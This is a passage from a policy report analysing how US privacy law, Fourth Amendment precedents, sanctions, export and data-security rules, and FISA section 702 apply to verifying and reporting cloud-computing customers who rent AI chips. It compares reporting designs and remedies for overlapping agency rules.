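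The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricts federal access to bank records but allows any report that a federal statute or regulation requires. FinCEN can therefore require a new report from banks by regulation without breaching that law, if the Bank Secrecy Act supports the report. The Stored Communications Act has no such general exception. Congress requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they discover, and it added matching exceptions to section 2702 of that act. A law creating cloud reports should therefore state that providers must file them despite the Stored Communications Act.

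Even without a new statute, C's provider could report some things. If C paid with a stolen card or attacked the provider's own network, the provider could report it to the police in order to protect its property. If C's machines were disabling a hospital's emergency systems, the provider could report that under the emergency exception. It could also share technical signs of an attack under the 2015 information sharing law, while that law remains in force. It could tell an agency that eleven customers each rent more than 570 chips, because that total doesn't identify anyone.

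If a provider received a complaint that a domestic customer was writing hacking tools, it could close the account or warn other providers, but it would have to wait for a subpoena before giving the government the customer's name.

### The Fourth Amendment cases

Congress can amend the Stored Communications Act, but it can't amend the Fourth Amendment by statute. The closest precedents for customer verification concern banks.

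In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court considered the original Bank Secrecy Act rules, which required banks to record who their customers were, copy checks above $100 and report cash transactions above $10,000. The challengers argued that a bank keeping records on the government's orders was seizing its customers' papers as the government's agent. The Court disagreed, noting that the government still needed legal process to see the records and that depositors could object when it used that process. The Court also said banks were not "conscripted neutrals", because they were parties to the checks they copied. A cloud provider is likewise a party to the contracts under which customers rent its computing.

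The reports were harder to defend, because they went to the government without any legal process. A lower court had struck them down, reasoning that the statute would let Treasury demand the details of almost any transaction. The Supreme Court looked instead at the rules Treasury had actually written, and upheld the reporting requirements by six votes to three. Justices Powell and Blackmun, whose votes were needed for the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions, since financial transactions can reveal a person's associations and beliefs.

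Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Supreme Court held that a man suspected of making untaxed whiskey had no Fourth Amendment interest in bank records that federal agents had obtained by subpoena, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank. The Court held this even though federal law required the bank to keep the records. This rule, called the third-party doctrine, is the main constitutional support for collecting customer records from companies.

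Cloud providers also have rights of their own. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to keep guests' details for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. SCOTUSblog's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) records that the Supreme Court struck it down, 5–4, because hotels had no chance to seek review before complying. JD Supra explains that police can easily provide that chance. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena on the spot, and a hotel that objects can have a neutral decision maker consider it. According to Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, the Court also seems to have narrowed the exception for "closely regulated" industries, which inspectors may visit without offering such review. The Court listed only four of these industries (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards), so cloud computing is unlikely to qualify.

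*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) was the first major exception to the third-party doctrine. Police had used court orders under section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act to get phone companies' records of a robbery suspect's movements. The Supreme Court ruled that the police needed a warrant, so complying with the Act isn't always enough.

The Supreme Court extended that exception in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000 in 2019, police got a warrant for Google's location records of every phone within 150 meters. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

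Justice Kagan, writing for five justices, held that the government conducted a search when it obtained Chatrie's location data from Google. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons, and three justices dissented. The majority rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data was too little to count and that Chatrie had given it to Google voluntarily. It treated location data differently from bank records because location data reveals far more and phone users don't really choose to share it. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid, so Chatrie could still lose.

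### What Chatrie means for cloud records

Some commentators think the ruling will eventually lead to the end of the third-party doctrine. According to Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), the ruling sharply limits the doctrine. In a post on TeachPrivacy (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove identifies three kinds of data that the doctrine may no longer cover: an exhaustive record of someone's life, data that people can't avoid sharing in daily life, and data that users regard as their own.

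But the majority distinguished *Miller* and did not overrule it, so the result for a cloud customer depends on the kind of record. C's name, payment details and chip count resemble bank records, because C supplied them to rent a machine and they reveal little else. The government almost certainly needs a warrant for C's code and data, since the Court named emails and documents on Google's servers as things that users reasonably see as their own.

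Power and traffic readings are harder to classify. Customers don't deliberately send these readings to the provider, and the readings can show what kind of work someone is doing. But the provider produces them to run its own business, and nobody needs to rent a cluster to take part in modern life. A court would probably allow the government to collect them about a company like B without a warrant if Congress had authorized it, but the outcome is less certain for an individual.

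### Four designs tested

The cautious design is to require providers to keep identity records and to give them to an agency only under a subpoena that the provider can contest. *California Bankers* supports the duty to keep records, and the Stored Communications Act doesn't restrict it. The subpoena is needed because both *Patel* and section 2703 of the Act require something like it.

Inspections need some care because an official who opens customers' files to see whether a provider checked them properly is receiving customer records. Congress could authorize this, as it has for bank examiners, or the agency could rely on private auditors who report on the provider without naming customers. The drawback of the design is that investigators have to know whom to ask about. For example, a hospital's logs might lead them to C's provider, but they would have no lead to B.

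Reports of computing use above a threshold would identify B, and they resemble the reports of cash transactions over $10,000 that the Supreme Court upheld in 1974. Requiring them would take a statute, which should list what each report must contain, including any power and traffic readings. Congress could also put the reporting duty on the customer, since the Stored Communications Act restricts only providers. B might not file, or might file a false report, but failing to file would then be an offense that could justify a subpoena to its provider.

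The constitutional risk seems modest. National Small Business United, a trade group, challenged the ownership reporting requirement in the Corporate Transparency Act, which would have covered some 32 million companies. A federal judge in Alabama struck the law down in 2024 as beyond Congress's powers. An appeals court reversed in December 2025 and held that the law did not, on its face, violate the Fourth Amendment. If Congress can demand ownership details from millions of small businesses without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing, it can probably demand them from a few hundred large renters of chips. The appeals court ruled before *Chatrie*, but owners' names resemble bank records much more than a log of someone's movements.

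A duty to report suspicious behavior is more delicate because it would apply to individuals like C. Congress would again have to authorize the reports and protect providers from lawsuits over them. It would also have to decide whether providers must look for suspicious behavior or only report what they notice. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated railroads' drug tests of their workers as government searches, partly because federal rules encouraged the tests. A provider that scanned C's files on federal orders would probably be carrying out a government search without a warrant.

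The child abuse law avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find but explicitly not requiring them to search. A cloud law could similarly require reports of victims' complaints, stolen cards and attack traffic. It could probably also require providers to monitor billing records, as banks monitor transactions, because *Miller* still covers such records.

Standing access, in which officials could search providers' systems at will, conflicts with nearly all of these rules. Section 2702 prohibits it, and it would deny providers the chance to contest each search that *Patel* requires. In *Chatrie* the government pointed out that police had taken only a small part of the data. Kagan answered that being able to choose that part from an "all-encompassing database" was a convenience for the police and did little to limit their power. Removing customers' names might not help,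 because the first data Google supplied was anonymous and the Court still found that a search had occurred.

Those arguments concerned location data, so a statute giving officials standing access to billing records might survive a court challenge, but one that also covered customers' code and data almost certainly would not. The monitoring plan that the 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill calls for could lead to either kind of access. A narrower alternative would let an agency ask every provider whether it serves a named suspect, as FinCEN can ask banks. Even that needs a statute, because a provider that answers "yes" discloses a customer record.

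### The privacy objection

The strongest objection is that customers don't hand over this information freely. *Miller* depends on a depositor choosing to share information with a bank. Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* argues that the doctrine overrides a contract between customer and company that the common law would have treated as binding. Gorsuch asked in his *Chatrie* opinion whether most Americans really expect no privacy in records that their banks, doctors or technology companies hold. The argument is stronger for customer verification, since a customer would show a provider a passport only because the government had ordered the provider to ask for it.

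Supporters can reply that a high threshold would affect very few people. At $3 per chip per hour, 570 chips cost about $41,000 a day, and hardly any private individual spends that much. The government would never see the customer's code without a warrant, and it would need a subpoena to get the name of anyone below the threshold. This seems a good answer for B, but it is weaker for C, whose name could reach the government through a suspicion report that no judge had reviewed. Review by a judge may not be much of a safeguard anyway. Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98 percent of warrant applications after a median review of three minutes.

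Thresholds for government access and reporting also tend to weaken over time. In 1970 a House committee promised that the records banks had to keep would be available only through existing legal process. Banks now also file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, which officials can search without legal process. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has not changed since the 1970s, when that sum was worth close to $80,000 in today's money.

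A computing threshold could erode faster, because chips keep getting more powerful and a fixed limit would reach customers renting fewer and fewer of them. Congress could protect smaller customers by having the threshold rise automatically as chips improve, but officials looking for dangerous AI would push for a lower one.

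## How existing federal rules already divide one cloud customer

Cloud providers already answer to several federal agencies about their customers. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (October 2026) advised data center developers to plan for foreign investment reviews, a Justice Department rule on personal data, and export controls, and to check who their tenants and cloud customers are. Sanctions, government contracts and surveillance law add other duties.

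Customer B, the Delaware company whose hidden foreign owners rent 3,000 chips in Virginia for six months, could face most of these rules between opening its account and losing it.

### Sign-up: Treasury's sanctions list

Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), keeps a list of blocked persons. Americans must refuse to serve a blocked person and freeze any of that person's property they hold. The same rules apply to any company at least half owned by blocked persons, and OFAC counts their combined stakes, including those held through other companies.

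No general regulation requires cloud providers to screen their customers. But OFAC can fine a provider that unknowingly served a blocked person, so large providers screen new accounts. B's provider checks the names of the company and its American front man and finds no match.

Screening works only if the provider knows who the real customer is. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million to OFAC and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) over sales to blocked persons and to customers in places such as Iran, Cuba and Crimea. Some of the sales went through resellers that hadn't given Microsoft full information about the end customers, and its screening missed companies owned by blocked persons. The two agencies settled with Microsoft jointly, and BIS reduced its penalty because of OFAC's.

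### The first months: the Justice Department's data rule

The Justice Department has its own rule to keep Americans' personal data from China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The main restrictions began on April 8, 2025, and the due diligence duties that October, according to the department's compliance guide, *Data Security Program* (2025). The rule was still in the federal code in mid-2026 (eCFR, *Designation of covered persons*).

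The rule applies when a deal gives one of these countries, or a "covered person", access to a large collection of sensitive data on Americans. For health records, "large" means more than 10,000 people, and for human genomes more than 100. Data about government staff or sensitive government sites can count at any volume. The Federal Register's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) defines covered persons as:

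- foreign companies organized or based in one of the six countries;
- foreign companies in which those countries or other covered persons hold at least 50 percent, counting all their stakes together;
- foreign individuals who work for those governments or companies, or who live mainly in one of the countries;
- anyone else, including an American, whom the attorney general designates.

The rule prohibits selling or licensing such data to a covered person. Hiring a covered person, buying services from one or accepting its investment is a "restricted transaction" if the deal gives it access to the data. The American company may go ahead only if it meets security requirements written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rule prohibits even these deals if they involve access to genomic data.

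A company that enters restricted transactions must also run a compliance program. It has to record what data is involved, who the other parties are, who owns them and how they will use the data. An officer certifies the program each year, an independent auditor reviews it, and the company keeps the records for ten years. An American company must file an annual report if covered persons or the listed countries own at least 25 percent of it and it engages in restricted transactions involving cloud computing.

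Most of this checking concerns a provider's staff, contractors and investors. A provider has to check customers when it sells them data, for example through an online marketplace. It can't sell to covered persons, and other foreign buyers must promise not to pass the data on to them. If the provider learns of or suspects a breach, it must tell the Justice Department within 14 days. Renting out chips alone gives the customer none of this data, so it doesn't require a check.

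B could therefore buy 50,000 Americans' health records from its provider's marketplace. In an example in the Federal Register text, an investor living in Venezuela owns half of a technology company organized only under US law. The investor is a covered person, but the company isn't. B would break the rule if it then gave its owners in Shanghai access to the records, but nobody would have checked for those owners when B bought them.

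The provider would probably not be liable for what B did next. A company breaks the rule only if it knew or reasonably should have known what was happening, and in the rule's examples, a software provider that had no sign of how its customer used the data is not liable. But if a new verification rule made the provider log B's connections from Shanghai, the Justice Department could argue that the provider should have known. The penalties are as heavy as those under the 2024 cloud proposal, because both rest on the same emergency powers law. Unless a lead agency settles with the Justice Department how providers may use what they learn about customers, some providers will prefer to learn as little as possible.

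### Expansion: foreign technology and government work

Suppose B starts selling a chatbot to American companies in its third month. B is then a supplier, and the Commerce Department can review technology from suppliers that a foreign adversary controls. The regulation expressly covers cloud computing services (May 2025 text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile). Commerce can prohibit a transaction or attach conditions to it.

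B's incorporation in Delaware would not exempt it from these reviews, because the test is who controls a company, wherever it is organized. Even a dominant minority stake can be enough. However, B has no general duty to report itself to Commerce, and an order against the chatbot would not necessarily end the chip rental. BIS conducts these reviews too, so one bureau applies two different ownership tests.

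Federal contracting rules also require a defense contractor that stores sensitive data with a commercial cloud provider to choose one that meets federal security standards. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that rules for contractors across the government are close to completion. They would require contractors to meet the NIST security standards that the Pentagon already applies and to report breaches within 72 hours.

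Such terms protect the government's own data and barely cover a provider's other customers. Some providers keep separate data centers for government work and admit only American companies with American account holders, requirements that B would meet on paper.

B would face much closer questioning about its ownership if it sought classified work. A company seeking clearance must disclose foreign owners with stakes as small as 5 percent, and Pentagon security officials examine the answers. B can avoid this check, the strictest on ownership, by not seeking classified work.

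### In the background: section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approved the overall procedures for up to a year at a time, so intelligence agencies didn't need an order for each target.

Ordinary cloud providers have been subject to section 702 since it began in 2008. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), a 2024 law extended section 702 to any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as homes, hotels and restaurants.

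The change probably brought in landlords who supply only floor space and electricity to companies with their own servers. The Stored Communications Act doesn't seem to cover these landlords. Goitein (2026), testifying for the Brennan Center, objected that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations".

Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but orders already in force remain binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the court can still hold a provider in contempt, and providers keep their protection from lawsuits. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to restore Section 702 through the annual defense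 bill.

The government can't target B under section 702, because B is an American company. It can target B's owners in Shanghai if their messages have intelligence value, though not as a pretext for watching someone in the United States. Section 702 surveillance is the only program described here that might reveal who owns B without anyone at B or the provider disclosing it. But the provider receives a secret order about particular email addresses or phone numbers, and its staff can't use that order to refuse B as a customer.

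FBI staff could also search the collected messages for B's name, usually with a supervisor's or lawyer's approval. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans' data in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. If Congress restores section 702 with the warrant requirement that privacy groups want, the FBI would probably need a court order to search for B's name, because B is legally American. If Congress does nothing, after March the government will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

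### Cancellation

Suppose that in the fourth month Treasury blocks a Shanghai company and the provider learns that this company owns B. The provider must stop the service, freeze any money B has prepaid instead of refunding it, and report to OFAC within ten business days. If the provider had closed the account over an unpaid bill, it could have refunded the balance and would not have had to report to Treasury.

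If an intelligence agency wanted the account kept open so it could keep reading the owners' messages, OFAC could issue a license that permits the service. But officials would first have to notice that their agencies were working against each other.

Justice Department prosecutors would take over any criminal case. In *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the department announced charges against defendants who allegedly conspired to send AI servers to China. B's chips never leave Virginia, so prosecutors would need a different legal theory, such as a willful breach of sanctions or of the data rule.

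### Different answers about the same owners

| Term | Used for | Who counts | Can a Delaware company count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign person | Export rules | People who aren't citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees; companies not organized under US law | No |
| Covered person | Justice Department's data rule | Foreign companies and individuals with the ties listed above | Only if the attorney general designates it |
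| Company headquartered in a D:5 country | BIS rule on remote access | Companies with their own or their ultimate parent's headquarters there | Yes, through its parent |
| Blocked person | Treasury sanctions | Anyone listed, and companies at least half owned by blocked persons | Yes |
| Person controlled by a foreign adversary | Commerce's technology reviews | Companies that an adversary controls, even through a minority stake | Yes |

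Suppose a holding company based in Singapore owns all of B. A blocked Shanghai company owns 30 percent of the holding company, an investor living in Shanghai owns 25 percent, and a Singaporean founder owns 45 percent. Later the blocked company buys 21 percentage points from the founder and reaches 51 percent.

| | Holding company, blocked stake at 30% | Customer B, blocked stake at 30% | Customer B, blocked stake at 51% |
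|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign person | Yes | No | No |
| Covered person | Yes | No | No |
| Headquartered in a D:5 country, or parent is | No | No | Yes |
| Blocked person | No | No | Yes |

When the blocked company owns 30 percent of the holding company, a provider may rent chips to the holding company but may not sell it a large set of American health records. Treasury counts only the blocked company's 30 percent, while the Justice Department adds the investor's stake and gets 55 percent. At 51 percent, the provider must freeze B's account, even though B still isn't a covered person. B also now has a Chinese parent under the BIS test, but that has no effect while its chips are in Virginia.

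The answer can also change without a share sale. If the Shanghai investor moves to Singapore and doesn't work for a covered person, the Justice Department no longer counts the investor's 25 percent, and the holding company stops being a covered person. According to CustomsMobile's *Person of a country of concern*, Treasury's separate rule on American investment abroad is based on citizenship, so a Chinese citizen who moved would still count under it.

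BIS tried to align one of its tests with Treasury's in September 2025, when it extended its restrictions on listed companies to affiliates they own at least half of. It suspended the rule that November, during a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. Until then, a listed company's wholly owned subsidiary can avoid the restrictions if it isn't on the list itself.

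### What fragmentation costs

Nobody seems to have measured what these overlapping checks cost cloud providers. The best evidence comes from rules on reporting cyberattacks. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 reporting requirements in force across 22 federal agencies, with more planned. Banks had 36 hours to notify their regulators, defense contractors had 72 hours, and hospitals had up to 60 days to report a large breach of patient records.

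The department recommended a common definition of a reportable incident, a model 72-hour deadline, a shared form and possibly a single website for filing. Progress since then has been modest. The coming contractor rules would use the 72-hour limit, up from eight hours in a January 2025 draft, and CISA's unfinished reporting rule uses it too. A shared deadline doesn't reduce the number of reports, because a company may still have to tell several agencies about the same attack.

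The count of 45 requirements is limited evidence because many apply to different industries, so no company faces them all. Providers can also reuse part of their customer checks. After tracing B's owners, a provider can apply several tests to the result. The larger costs may be legal advice on borderline cases and the business lost when a cautious provider turns away honest customers.

### A case for overlap

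Overlap can also catch what one agency misses. Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets were opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In January 2010, the bank's main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, learned of about 700 whistleblower complaints related to the bank's sales incentives. The agency's own review in 2017 concluded that it had not acted promptly or effectively.

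After a newspaper investigation, the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank in May 2015. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city, the Comptroller and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. By then it had identified about two million accounts that customers might not have authorized.

The Comptroller already had the complaints, so better information sharing alone would not have fixed the problem. The city attorney's power to sue without waiting for the Comptroller made the difference. In cloud oversight, a second agency might similarly act against B after the lead agency had reviewed the same report and taken no further action. One case can't show how often this happens, and journalists did much of the early work.

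### Three remedies

Under a single filing, providers would send ownership and usage information to one lead agency, which would pass it to the others. Each agency could keep its own test, because the tests mostly draw on the same facts: who owns the customer, how much each owner holds, where the owners live and where the companies are based. Banks already work this way when they send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN.

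Besides individual owners, the form should list the total share held from the countries of concern. If five Shanghai residents each own 11 percent of B's holding company, they hold 55 percent together and the holding company is a covered person. A form that lists only owners above 25 percent, as the 2024 proposal did, would omit all five. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent would include them but still omit eleven people with 5 percent each. Congress would still have to pass a law allowing the filing despite the Stored Communications Act.

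A single filing would not replace sanctions screening, which has to happen before service starts. It also would not replace section 702 orders, because the government can't list secret targets on a shared form.

A shared definition would save providers more legal work, but the agencies have reasons to differ. Treasury wants a clear line that banks can apply to millions of payments. BIS cares which company ends up with the results of the computing, and the Justice Department worries about who can see the data. If every agency adopted the broadest test, providers would have to turn away customers that no agency considers dangerous, while under the narrowest, B could satisfy every agency with its Delaware incorporation papers.

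With a common definition, a single trade concession could also weaken several agencies' rules at once. When the government suspended the BIS affiliates rule, Treasury's sanctions and the Justice Department's data rule continued to apply. Agencies could more safely agree on how to calculate ownership, such as how to add up stakes held through several companies, and keep the rest of their definitions separate.

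A White House coordinator could settle conflicts that no single department can, such as whether to freeze B's account or keep watching its owners. The White House already does some of this work. BIS said the National Security Council had a part in the November rule.

A coordinator would be poorly placed to receive thousands of filings or inspect providers, and a new president could abolish a post that exists only by executive order. Courts don't treat the National Security Council as an agency under the public records law, so providers would struggle to learn how officials had interpreted a shared rule.

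Congress created the position of National Cyber Director in the White House in 2021. The director's office has worked since 2023 to align cybersecurity rules, but it has lacked the power to make agencies change them. A 2024 Senate bill that did not pass would have put the director in charge of a committee to align the rules. A coordinator for customer verification would need at least the power to set deadlines for agencies' decisions, because B needs only six months.
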